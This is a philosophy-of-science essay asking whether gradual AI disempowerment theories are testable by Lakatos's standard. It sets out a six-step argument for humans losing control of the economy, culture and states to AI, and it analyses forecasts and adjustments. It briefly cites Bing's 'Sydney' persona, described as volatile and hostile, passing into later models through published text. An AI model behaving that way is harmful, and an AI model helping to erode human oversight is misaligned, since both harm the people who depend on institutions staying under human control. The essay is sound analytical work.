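# Are gradual disempowerment theories testable? Lakatos's standard of progressive and degenerating research programmes

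## What are gradual disempowerment theories, and what is Lakatos's test?

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over society as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people step by step. It contrasts with the more familiar scenario of sudden takeover, in which AI systems quickly seize control against human wishes. Theories of gradual disempowerment hold that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system ever rebelled. Companies would find machine workers cheaper, and governments would come to rely on machines for revenue and security. Institutions would then need people less and have less reason to serve them.

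Such a theory seems hard to test because it describes slow changes in whole societies, and the feared outcome has not happened. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics, developed a standard for judging theories that no single observation can settle. He looked at how a body of theory changes over the years and asked whether its supporters use it to predict new facts or only revise it to fit known ones.

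### The argument in six steps

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues gave the argument its fullest form in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). The International Conference on Machine Learning published their shorter version, *Position*, that July. The six researchers call a system "aligned" to the degree that it gives people what they want, and they apply the word to markets and governments as well as to AI.

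1. People live within large systems, such as economies and governments, which they influence and which in turn shape their future. These systems now serve human wishes fairly well, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. Two things keep them in line. People control them explicitly, through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy. People also control them implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
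3. If AI supplies the labour and thought, both forms of control weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people ever did.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If many of them drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

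Gradual disempowerment theories rely heavily on implicit control. Behind it is the dependence claim, which holds that institutions serve people largely because they need people's labour, taxes, loyalty and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections do, and that its importance is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society without it. This also means nobody has directly observed what happens when the dependence goes, so the evidence has to come from partial cases.

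Kulveit and colleagues begin their argument about the economy with the example of a cup of coffee. A customer in a rich country can reliably buy one because farmers, shippers, baristas and many others work for pay, and the customer has money to spend mainly because he or she works too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of national output, and the labour share, the part of national income paid for work, has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. They infer that the economy produces what people want because human work earns most of the money. If AI did the work, the money would by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what households want. Explicit control would also weaken, since a strike puts little pressure on an employer that can replace workers with machines.

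No one needs to intend this result. A firm that keeps close human oversight of its decisions may lose to a firm that does not. Developers can copy an AI system for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes apply to human labour, and AI labour has few equivalents. People who expect machines to take over an occupation stop training for it, which hastens the change. Kulveit and colleagues add a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. Under that model, a few years of rising pay would not be evidence against the theory.

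For culture, Kulveit and colleagues draw on the study of cultural evolution, which treats ideas and practices as things that spread from host to host. Harmful ideas have always spread, but ideologies that ruined their followers tended to die out. AI systems that write, recommend and read could remove this limit by keeping an idea in circulation without human believers. Their example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company. The example shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one model to another through published text. It does not show culture spreading without humans, because people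 posted the conversations and reported on them, and Kulveit and colleagues also describe the harm as small.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government that needs educated workers, willing taxpayers and loyal troops has to offer them something in return. Following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, they trace more inclusive institutions to this need. Rentier states, which live on oil income or similar rents, depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. If it also automated its police and army, it would no longer risk officers refusing an order to fire on a crowd. Elections could continue, but citizens would have much less bargaining power.

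Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to correct a failing one shifts the burden between them. If the state taxed AI profits and shared them out, citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them, so the remedy for the economy would put more strain on politics. Influence between institutions can also be harmful, they note, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape policy and public attitudes. They show that redistribution carries a danger, but its severity depends on whether democratic institutions can survive once the government no longer needs its citizens. Because this is the same dependence claim made in the second step, the fifth step can be no stronger than the second.

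### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose their share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even basic needs. Each degree takes a different form in the economy, culture and the state.

| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
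| Economy | People live well on investments, welfare or a basic income, while the labour share falls towards zero and AI systems make more and more of the decisions. | AI-run activity outbids people for land, energy and raw materials, and markets stop supplying some necessities. |
| Culture | Human art flourishes, but AI systems produce most of what circulates and choose what people see. | Culture changes too fast for people to follow, or exploits their weaknesses for purposes that do them no good. |
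| State | Crime falls, services improve and people still vote, while officials rely on AI to draft, interpret and carry out the law. | The state manages people as a threat or a nuisance, under laws they cannot understand. |

Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America today, many of whom make more elaborate art and reach wider audiences than before but remain marginal within modern states.

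Rapid growth and rising living standards would count against a forecast of absolute disempowerment for the same period, but not against a forecast of relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues expect prosperity to accompany relative disempowerment and perhaps to hide it. Testing that forecast therefore requires measuring influence itself, for instance by counting how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

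### Why a failed prediction does not settle the matter

The obvious way to test a theory is to derive a prediction and see whether it comes true. Karl Popper, the philosopher who did most to develop this idea, argued in 1934 that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation could conflict with it. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, a radio talk for the Open University, Lakatos (1973) explained that this requires a theory's supporters to specify in advance an observation or experiment that could falsify it. The claim that all swans are white easily meets this requirement, because one black swan would refute it.

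Serious theories rarely work like that. Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation do not, by themselves, tell an astronomer what will appear in the sky tonight. The astronomer must add the positions, masses and speeds of the planets. An extra assumption of this sort, without which no observable prediction follows, is an auxiliary hypothesis. Write *H* for the theory, *A* for all the auxiliary hypotheses together and *O* for the predicted observation. A failed test then has this form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) sets out in much the same way:

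- If *H* and *A* are both true, then *O*.
- *O* does not occur.
- Therefore *H* and *A* are not both true.

Logic alone shows only that *H* is false, something in *A* is false, or both. Philosophers associate this point with the French physicist Pierre Duhem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls it holist underdetermination. Because we test hypotheses in groups, a failed prediction doesn't show which of them are false.

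The group of assumptions behind a prediction is larger than it looks. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, imagined astronomers who test a theory of gravity on distant bodies that only a radio telescope can detect. If the readings contradict the theory, the astronomers may doubt either the theory of gravity or the theory of how radio telescopes work. Nearly every prediction also assumes that nothing else has interfered.

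Scientists who blamed the main theory whenever a prediction first failed would sometimes have rejected an idea that was right. If the Earth moves round the Sun, the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly against the more distant ones over the year. Copernicus published his Sun-centred system in 1543, but astronomers did not detect this shift until 1838. He was right about the Earth's motion, but the stars were too far away for earlier instruments to detect the shift.

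A forecast about AI and society would face the same difficulty. Suppose somebody infers from the six steps that the American labour share will drop well below 60 per cent by 2035, and it does not. The inference also relied on assumptions about how quickly firms adopt AI, how governments respond, and how statisticians divide the income of the self-employed between work and capital. A supporter could give up any one of these assumptions and keep the dependence claim. An observer could not tell from the failed forecast alone whether that was a sensible revision or an excuse.

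### Research programmes

Lakatos's solution, in *Science as Successful Prediction* (1970), was to judge a series of theories, *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃ and so on, rather than each theory alone. Each new version modifies the last to deal with some anomaly, an observation that does not fit. A series whose members share a common centre forms a research programme. He held that only a series can be scientific or unscientific, and that applying either word to an isolated theory is a category mistake.

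Gradual disempowerment can be treated this way because the idea has a history. Kulveit and colleagues present their paper as following several earlier works, including Paul Christiano's 2019 warning of a slow-rolling catastrophe and Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's 2023 account of automated companies that trade with one another until they no longer need people. These works differ in their details, but all concern people gradually losing control.

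A research programme has a hard core, the claims that its supporters decide not to give up when a prediction fails. For Newton's followers, these were the laws of motion and gravitation. Supporters instead change the auxiliary hypotheses around the core, which Lakatos called the protective belt. He called the rule against blaming the core the negative heuristic. On its own, this rule would let supporters defend the core however many predictions failed, and he paired it with a positive heuristic, a loose plan for developing the programme and improving the belt.

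Newton's work shows what such a plan looks like. He began with a single planet, treated as a point, moving round a fixed Sun. That model contradicted his third law, which requires the planet to pull on the Sun too, so he let both revolve about their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, gave them size, made them spin, and let them pull on one another. He made few of these changes in response to surprising observations. He knew that his first models were false and roughly how he would replace them.

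Kulveit and colleagues do not divide their six steps into a hard core and a protective belt, so a critic has to reconstruct the division. But they have something like a positive heuristic, which is to take an institution, ask what it needs from people, and work out what changes when AI provides it. They apply this method to the economy, culture and states, and say that similar arguments could cover research and law.

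Lakatos judged a programme by the series of versions that changes to the belt produce. The series is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some fact that the previous version gave no reason to expect. It is empirically progressive if observation also confirms some of these predictions. Lakatos called a series progressive only if it is both, and degenerating otherwise. The predictions have to be novel, which roughly means that the theorist did not build them in and that rival theories make them unlikely. Finding another white swan, for example, is not progress for the theory that all swans are white.

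Lakatos's standard example of degeneration was Marxism, a theory about society. Marxists had predicted that the working class would sink into absolute poverty and that the first socialist revolution would break out in the most industrially advanced society. Living standards rose, and the revolution came in Russia. Marxists explained the first failure with a theory of imperialism and also explained the second, but Lakatos judged that they devised these explanations after the event and that none led to a successful new prediction. He said Marxism "lagged behind the facts". His reading of Marxism is open to argument, but his account of ad hoc adjustment does not depend on it. An ad hoc adjustment saves a theory from a failed prediction without yielding a new prediction that observation confirms.

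### Neptune and Vulcan

Two episodes from nineteenth-century astronomy show why the test depends on results over time. By the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that astronomers had calculated for it. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier and the English mathematician John Couch Adams, working separately, kept Newton's laws and rejected an auxiliary hypothesis, the assumption that no large planet lay beyond Uranus. Each calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. Le Verrier sent his calculations to Johann Gottfried Galle at the Berlin Observatory. Cosmos' *Le Verrier lost an asteroid belt but found a planet* recounts that Galle located the planet, Neptune, almost immediately. It lay within a degree of the predicted spot.

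Le Verrier then turned to Mercury. Its perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, shifts slowly from one orbit to the next, and he found that it shifted slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. Sheehan and Misch (2016), in *A special centennial*, give the later figure for the excess as 43 arcseconds per century, or about a hundredth of a degree. In September 1859 Le Verrier proposed that an undiscovered planet, or a belt of small bodies, lay closer to the Sun than Mercury, the same kind of explanation that had worked for Uranus. The proposed planet became known as Vulcan.

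Astronomers knew to look for Vulcan as a dark spot crossing the face of the Sun. One of Le Verrier's colleagues at the Academy of Sciences also recommended searching during a solar eclipse, according to PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't*. A country doctor, Edmond Modeste Lescarbault, reported that he had seen such a spot in March 1859. According to Armagh Planetarium, however, the object's estimated mass was only 0.06 of Mercury's, too little to account for the anomaly. Nobody confirmed that Vulcan existed. In 1915 Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's motion without an extra planet.

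Both times, Le Verrier kept Newton's laws, proposed an unseen planet, and derived a prediction that observers could check. Both moves were therefore theoretically progressive, but only the first was empirically progressive, because observers found Neptune and never found Vulcan. By Lakatos's 1970 definitions, the Vulcan hypothesis still counts as scientific because it predicted a new fact, though it did not advance the programme. It would have been worse if its supporters had declared Vulcan invisible to every possible instrument, because they would have protected Newton's laws without predicting anything.

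One failure of this kind does not condemn a programme. In his 1968 paper, Lakatos imagined a planet that strays from the path Newton's theory predicts. An astronomer proposes that an unseen neighbour is responsible and asks for a bigger telescope to find it. When the telescope shows nothing, he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the neighbour, calculates the cloud's position and sends a satellite to look for it. Lakatos would call such a sequence progressive if every step added a new testable prediction and observation confirmed one from time to time.

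He also held that an anomaly alone cannot overthrow a theory; a better theory has to replace it. Astronomers could not explain Mercury's 43 arcseconds for over half a century, and he thought they were right to keep Newton's theory in the meantime. To replace an old theory, a new one must explain what the old one explained successfully, predict facts that the old one made improbable or ruled out, and have some of those predictions confirmed. Einstein's theory met all three conditions. It accounted for Mercury and also predicted that the apparent distance between two stars would change when the Sun was near their line of sight, which astronomers could measure during an eclipse.

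Such a verdict describes how a series of theories has performed up to a certain date. It does not prove any of them true or false. Lakatos thought Newton's programme was possibly the most successful in the history of science, yet its central laws turned out not to be exactly right. A theory can also perform badly because of a mistaken assumption outside its central claim. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout claimed that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight was measured at about 35.5, and by 1860 a leading experimenter, Jean Stas, had concluded that the idea had no foundation. The mistake was in an unstated auxiliary hypothesis, that chemical methods can separate any two pure elements. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37, that behave alike in chemical reactions. Physicists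 worked this out only in the twentieth century.

Lakatos asked critics to treat young programmes leniently and warned that some take decades to produce their first successes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his verdicts also come in degrees and can be reversed, since a degenerating programme may recover. Others have objected that a standard this lenient never clearly requires anyone to abandon a programme. The fullest statement of gradual disempowerment appeared only in January 2025. Lakatos's test can show whether the theories have begun to predict new facts, but not whether people will eventually lose control.

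## When is a prediction novel, and when is an adjustment ad hoc?

Anyone who applies Lakatos's test has to decide which predictions are novel and which adjustments are ad hoc. Philosophers have argued about both since the 1970s, and the choice of definition can change the result. For example, Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit is among the most admired successes in physics, but it was not a novel prediction in Lakatos's original sense.

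### Three senses of novelty

Lakatos first held that a fact is novel for a theory if nobody knew it when the theorist proposed the theory, which Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, calls the temporal account. Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, gave the return of Halley's comet and the discovery of Neptune as favourite examples. But this account makes a theory's support depend on accidents of timing. Copernicus's system predicted that Venus would show phases like the Moon's, but astronomers could not confirm this without a telescope. On this account, his programme had no novel success for about seventy years after 1543, although Kepler and Galileo had good reasons to take it up.

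Elie Zahar, who wrote about the Copernican case with Lakatos, proposed a different test in 1973. A fact is novel for a theory if the theorist did not use it in building the theory, however long people have known it. Astronomers had known about Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds for decades, but Einstein did not design general relativity to produce them, so they are a novel fact for his theory. The apparent backward motion of the planets is likewise novel for Copernicus's theory. Planets sometimes seem to stop and move backwards across the sky, as observers on a moving Earth should see when Earth overtakes another planet or is overtaken by one. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, had to add a smaller circle to each planet's path and adjust it until it matched the observations.

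The philosopher Alan Musgrave objected that Zahar's test depends on biography. If one scientist uses a fact to reach a theory and another reaches the same theory without it, the fact would support the theory for only one of them. John Worrall, who developed Zahar's idea, answers that what matters is whether anyone *needs* the fact to arrive at the theory. His example in *Theory-Confirmation and History* (2006) is the wave theory of light, which does not fix the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can shine the light through two slits a distance *d* apart onto a screen at distance *D*, measure the distance *X* from the central band of the pattern to the next one, and calculate the wavelength:

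λ = *dX* / √(*X*² + *D*²)

If light is a wave, the spacing of the interference fringes is excellent evidence for the wavelength of sodium light. It is not evidence that light is a wave, because a different spacing would have given a different wavelength. If the same wavelength then correctly predicts the pattern for a single slit, that result does support the wave theory. Similarly, an economist who used past wages to set the speed of automation in a model of disempowerment could not count those wages as evidence for the dependence claim.

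In 1974 Musgrave himself proposed comparing a theory with its best current rival and counting a fact as novel if the rival does not predict it. Mercury's orbit is novel for Einstein's theory by this test, since Newton's theory got it wrong. Worrall thinks the test is too strict. Newton's theory and Einstein's both explain the precession of the equinoxes, a slow change in the direction of the Earth's axis. On Musgrave's account, the precession supported Newton's theory in 1900 and stopped supporting it once Einstein's theory appeared, though neither Newton's theory nor the Earth had changed. Worrall concludes that the precession supports both theories and gives no reason to prefer either. That seems right, and it narrows the use of Musgrave's test to picking out the facts that can decide between two theories.

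The three senses can disagree about the same fact. In the table, the last row is an imagined case.

| Fact and theory | Unknown at the time? | Not used in building the theory? | Not expected on the rival theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun bends starlight by 1.75 arcseconds (general relativity) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds (general relativity) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Precession of the equinoxes (general relativity) | No | Yes | No |
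| A future fall in the labour share that ordinary economics of automation also predicts (gradual disempowerment) | Yes | Yes | No |

Every forecast about the future passes the temporal test, so it cannot separate good forecasts about AI and society from trivial ones. The harder requirements are that the theorist did not use the predicted fact to construct the theory and that a rival theory makes that fact unlikely. Dates still matter as evidence, because a theorist who published a forecast before the event could not have used the outcome.

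A critic also has to name the rival view. A falling labour share would surprise someone who expects AI to raise wages faster than profits, but not someone who expects machines to take over much of the work while elections, courts and welfare states go on serving people. Only the second person disagrees with the dependence claim itself, so a forecast tests that claim only if this person would expect it to fail.

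### Three kinds of ad hoc change

Lakatos numbered three kinds of ad hoc adjustment, which we will call empty, unconfirmed and foreign to the programme.

An empty change adds no testable content. Worrall's example is a defence of the belief that God created the world in 4004 BC. Fossils look like strong evidence against it, but a believer can reply that God made the rocks with skeleton-like patterns already in them. The revised belief fits every fossil anyone has dug up and would have fitted any others equally well.

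An unconfirmed change adds new predictions, but observation has confirmed none of them. Lakatos's example, in his essay for Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, is a 1924 theory of radiation by Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater, whose new predictions all failed. Vulcan is another example, and Neptune was one briefly, between Le Verrier's calculation and Galle's observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) explains that the category includes untested predictions, so the label may be temporary. In 1936 the physicist Paul Dirac mocked the neutrino, which some of his colleagues had proposed to preserve the law of conservation of energy, but physicists detected the particle twenty years later.

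A change is foreign to a programme if it does not come from the programme's positive heuristic, its own plan for development, even if the change successfully predicts new facts. Ancient astronomers set out to explain the heavens by uniform motion in circles. Ptolemy matched the planets' varying speeds by introducing the equant, a point away from the centre of the circle from which the motion would look uniform. Copernicus complained that this abandoned the astronomers' original aim. Lakatos counted a programme as degenerating if it advanced only by foreign changes, even when some of their predictions came true.

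Bohr's theory of the atom shows that a scientist can defend a theory against contrary evidence without doing any of these things. His 1913 model of hydrogen, with one electron circling a nucleus, was supposed to give every wavelength of light that hydrogen emits. The astronomer Edward Pickering had found a series of lines in starlight that did not fit, and Alfred Fowler had produced the same lines in a tube of hydrogen and helium. Bohr kept his model and proposed that the lines came from helium atoms that had lost an electron. He predicted that they would also appear in a tube of helium and chlorine, without hydrogen, and they did. Fowler then pointed out that the measured wavelengths differed slightly from Bohr's figures. Bohr replied that he had treated the nucleus as fixed, although the electron and the nucleus both revolve about their common centre of gravity. He replaced the electron's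 mass *m* with *m* / (1 + *m*/*M*), where *M* is the mass of the nucleus, and Fowler conceded that the new figures were right. Newton had made the same correction for a planet and the Sun. Bohr had intended from the start to drop the fixed nucleus, and doing so gave him better predictions.

The same distinctions apply to gradual disempowerment. Suppose that its supporters forecast a steep fall in the labour share by 2035 and the fall does not come. They might offer any of these invented explanations:

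- People have already lost their influence, in a way that no statistic can detect. This is empty.
- Firms are holding on to staff only until their current contracts expire, so large redundancies will follow within two years. This is unconfirmed until the two years are up, and it stays unconfirmed if the redundancies do not happen.
- The heads of the leading AI companies have scruples about replacing people. This predicts that companies with more scrupulous leaders will replace fewer workers, which may be true. But it is foreign to a programme that explains what institutions do by what they need, and that expects competition to punish firms for their scruples.

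The second explanation could become a success for the programme if large redundancies followed on schedule and rival theories gave no reason to expect them. The programme would then have replaced a failed forecast with a better one.

Whether a theory is worth defending after a failed prediction may also depend on its record. In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who had discussed these distinctions with Lakatos in 1969, argued that it is worth defending if it has already made precise and unexpected predictions that succeeded. Newton's theory had been making such predictions for more than a century when Uranus was found to depart from its predicted orbit. A theory first set out in full in 2025 has had little time to build a similar record, though Lakatos would have allowed it some leniency because it is new.

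### Why prediction counts for more than accommodation

To accommodate a fact is to adjust a theory until it fits something already known. Lakatos gave a theory no credit for this, but it is not obvious why he was so strict, since a theory and a fact stand in the same logical relation whichever came first. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who predict successfully only seem to do better because they usually had some independent reason for proposing their theory.

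A fact can also clearly support a hypothesis that somebody built from it. The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives the example of a teacher who works out the average of her students' test scores. The scores are conclusive evidence for the average she calculated from them.

In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober explain why prediction still often matters. Real data contain errors and accidents as well as a pattern. A theorist who adjusts a theory until it fits every detail will fit the accidents too. This is called overfitting, and it makes the theory do badly on new data. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through any ten points on a graph, even random ones, and still be useless for predicting an eleventh.

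Their argument uses a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, who found a way to estimate how well a family of curves will predict new data:

score = log *P*(data | best-fitting curve) − *k*

The first term measures how closely the best curve in the family fits, and *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose a family with two parameters has a fit of −12, which gives it a score of −14. A family with nine parameters fits more closely, at −8, but scores −17, so the simpler family should predict better.

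Hitchcock and Sober then imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny builds her theory from the first part of a set of data and correctly predicts the rest. Annie sees all the data before she proposes a theory. If an observer can examine both theories and compute their scores, it makes no difference that Penny predicted some of the data and Annie did not. If the observer cannot, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, but Annie's close fit is not.

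Gradual disempowerment theories are among those for which prediction matters. Kulveit and colleagues state their argument mostly in words, and nobody can count the adjustable parameters in a verbal account of how states, markets and cultures interact. If the account fits the last thirty years, a reader cannot tell how much of the fit came from its flexibility. Successful forecasts would help readers judge this.

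The breadth of the theories creates a related problem, because someone looking for signs of disempowerment could search hundreds of measures of the economy, culture and government, and some are bound to have moved in the predicted direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, a study that compared many experiences of infancy, such as nursing, weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. The researchers found several high correlations, but they had compared so many pairs that chance alone would probably have produced some. Mayo uses the case to defend a rule against choosing hypotheses after seeing the results. A supporter of a disempowerment theory can avoid the problem by naming the measures in advance and reporting on all of them.

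Accommodation may have an advantage over prediction. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that researchers who had their data before they formed their hypothesis are less likely to have manipulated or invented the data to fit it. This advantage matters little for the labour share, which government statisticians calculate for other purposes. It would matter more for an index of human influence that the theory's own supporters designed and scored.

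### Risky and safe forecasts

A prediction made in advance can still be a weak test. Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, complained that researchers in "soft" areas of psychology seldom refute or confirm their theories, which fade away as people lose interest. He had identified one cause in a 1967 paper that Lakatos quoted with approval. Physicists usually predict a quantity, such as 1.75 arcseconds, so better instruments make the test harder to pass. Psychologists often predict only that one group will score higher than another. Two large groups nearly always differ a little, and a precise enough study will detect the difference, so a worthless theory has about a 50% chance of passing.

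Forecasts about social trends can be weaker still. If something has been falling for years, a forecast that it will keep falling is much more likely than not to be right, even with no theory behind it. To run a serious risk of being wrong, a forecaster has to say how large the change will be, when it will happen, or where the trend will and will not appear.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much the risk matters. Let *T* be the theory, *R* its rival and *E* the predicted outcome, and let *P*(*E* | *T*) stand for the probability of *E* if *T* is true. In its odds form the rule is:

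*P*(*T* | *E*) / *P*(*R* | *E*) = (*P*(*T*) / *P*(*R*)) × (*P*(*E* | *T*) / *P*(*E* | *R*))

The odds on the theory after the outcome equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the outcome if the theory is true divided by its probability if the rival is true.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer gives a theory of gradual disempowerment a probability of 0.2 and its only rival, that institutions will keep serving people, a probability of 0.8. The odds on the theory are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A supporter of the theory makes a safe forecast and a risky one. The safe forecast is that the labour share will be lower in ten years than it is now. The observer gives this a probability of 0.9 if the theory is true and 0.7 if the rival is true. The risky forecast is that governments that come to rely mainly on taxes from AI companies will cut spending on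 schools, while similar governments that still rely on taxing wages will not. The observer gives this a probability of 0.4 if the theory is true and 0.05 if the rival is true.

If the safe forecast comes true, the odds rise to 0.25 × 0.9/0.7, or about 0.32 (a probability of 0.24). If the risky one comes true, they rise to 0.25 × 0.4/0.05, or 2 (a probability of 0.67). For a failure, the calculation uses the probabilities that the outcome does *not* occur, so if the risky forecast fails, the odds drop to 0.25 × 0.6/0.95, or about 0.16.

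| Forecast | Probability on the theory | Probability on the rival | Theory's probability if the forecast comes true | Theory's probability if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Risky | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.14 |

The theory would need nine independent successes with safe forecasts to gain more support than it would from one success with a risky forecast, and social trends are seldom independent of one another. A failed safe forecast counts more heavily against the theory than a failed risky one, because the safe forecast was almost certain to succeed if the theory was true. The risky forecast would fail six times in ten even if the theory were true, so one such failure is a poor reason to abandon the theory. A forecast that nobody has yet been able to check does not change the odds that the theory is true.

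The same arithmetic shows how a theory that can accommodate any outcome can lose support. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that supporters could explain a fall in the labour share, a rise or no change equally well by choosing different auxiliary hypotheses. Before the event, the theory then gives each outcome a probability of one third. If the rival gives "no change" a probability of 0.6 and the labour share does not change, the theory's probability falls from 0.2 to about 0.12. Supporters can point out that one version of their theory fits the facts perfectly and has risen in probability from 0.07 to 0.12. But it has risen only because the result ruled out the other two versions, and the claim that all three share has become less probable.

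Lakatos did not score theories this way. He took seriously Popper's argument that every scientific theory has a probability of zero, whatever the evidence. Worrall objects, more practically, that Bayes' rule leaves people free to choose their starting probabilities. Two observers who begin at 0.2 and 0.01 will still disagree after the same successful prediction, although they can agree that it multiplied the odds by eight. Agreeing on that is easier if they settle the likelihoods beforehand, because once people know an outcome happened, it is very hard to judge how probable it would have seemed.

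These are the questions to ask about a forecast:

- Did its author publish it before the outcome, along with any others that failed?
- Did the theorist need this fact, or the trend that it continues, to build the theory?
- Which rival theory is it meant to count against, and how likely is the outcome on that rival?
- Does it give a size, a date or a place, or only a direction?
- Does it depend on the dependence claim, or would it follow just from AI getting better and cheaper?

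And about an adjustment:

- What does the revised theory predict that the old one did not?
- Has anyone checked, and was the prediction right?
- Could supporters have reached the change by asking what institutions need from people, or did only the failed forecast suggest it?

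## What do the theories hold fixed, and what do they forecast?

To tell whether supporters of gradual disempowerment are developing their theory or making excuses for it, critics need to know which claims the supporters would keep after a failed forecast. Kulveit and colleagues do not divide their six steps this way, so the hard core and protective belt below are a reconstruction that none of the theorists has endorsed.

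### A proposed core and belt

The hard core consists of two claims:

- Institutions serve people largely because they need people. This is the dependence claim.
- Competition rewards institutions that replace people with AI once AI does the work better or more cheaply, and institutions that hold back lose ground. This can be called the competition claim.

Gradual disempowerment follows only if both claims are true. If only the competition claim is true, machines may take over nearly all work while governments and firms keep serving people for other reasons, such as law, habit or the need to win votes. If only the dependence claim is true, institutions may keep people in their posts and continue to need them.

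The wording of the dependence claim affects how easily evidence could count against it. In their summary, Kulveit and colleagues write that institutions have stayed in line with human interests "only because of the necessity of human participation". A single institution that reliably served people it did not need would refute that claim. In their main argument, however, they also give some credit to deliberate control, such as voting, which fits a weaker version with "largely" in place of "only". A few exceptions would not refute the weaker version, so a critic would have to show that exceptions are common.

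The protective belt contains at least three assumptions, about how fast automation advances, how disempowerment spreads between the economy, culture and the state, and how weak resistance will be. Supporters of the theories already disagree about all three.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a process in which people's economic role dwindles within decades and democracy loses its substance over about thirty years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks humanity could pass the point of no return in less than five to ten years.

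Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowerment as spreading through pressures that act on each system separately and then reinforce one another. In *Memetic Capture* (2026), the spread starts with culture. A distorted culture produces bad politics, which produces bad economic regulation. That regulation speeds up the adoption of AI, which distorts culture further.

Kulveit and colleagues expect legal limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that gives up AI's economic benefits may fall behind one that does not. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, are more hopeful about resistance. They propose developing technology that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and they deny that disempowerment is inevitable.

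*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these accounts also assume AI will keep improving without interruption. This assumption belongs in the protective belt too, because if progress stopped, institutions would still need people, and claims about what happens when they don't would go untested.

Supporters also disagree about which kind of dependence matters most. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise taxes, among other things. Mowshowitz doubts that taxation is crucial and stresses that rulers need people to do the work and have to worry about rebellion. This disagreement could make the core hard to test. If a government stopped relying on income tax and treated its citizens no worse, a supporter could reply that it still needed their labour. To prevent this, supporters would have to say beforehand which kind of dependence they expect to matter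 most.

### Do related theories share the core?

A good reconstruction should fit other theories of the same kind and exclude theories that only look similar. This one closely fits Drago and Laine's theory of the "intelligence curse", in which large organisations such as states and companies lose their incentive to invest in people once they can use AI instead. Drago and Laine think these organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the organisations' hold on power through votes or revolt. This is nearly the dependence claim, although Kulveit and colleagues treat voting as a separate, explicit form of control.

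Drago and Laine also rely on the competition claim. They imagine a chief executive in 2030 who can buy an AI system that works 20 per cent faster than any junior employee, does the job 10 per cent better and costs $10,000 a year. A firm that refuses to use it loses to competitors. They call the process that follows "pyramid replacement". A firm first hires fewer juniors, then stops hiring them, then dismisses those it has. AI later takes over the work of managers and, at some firms, of the chief executive. Drago and Laine allow that regulation, trade unions and sceptical managers could slow this down, which would change the protective belt but not the hard core.

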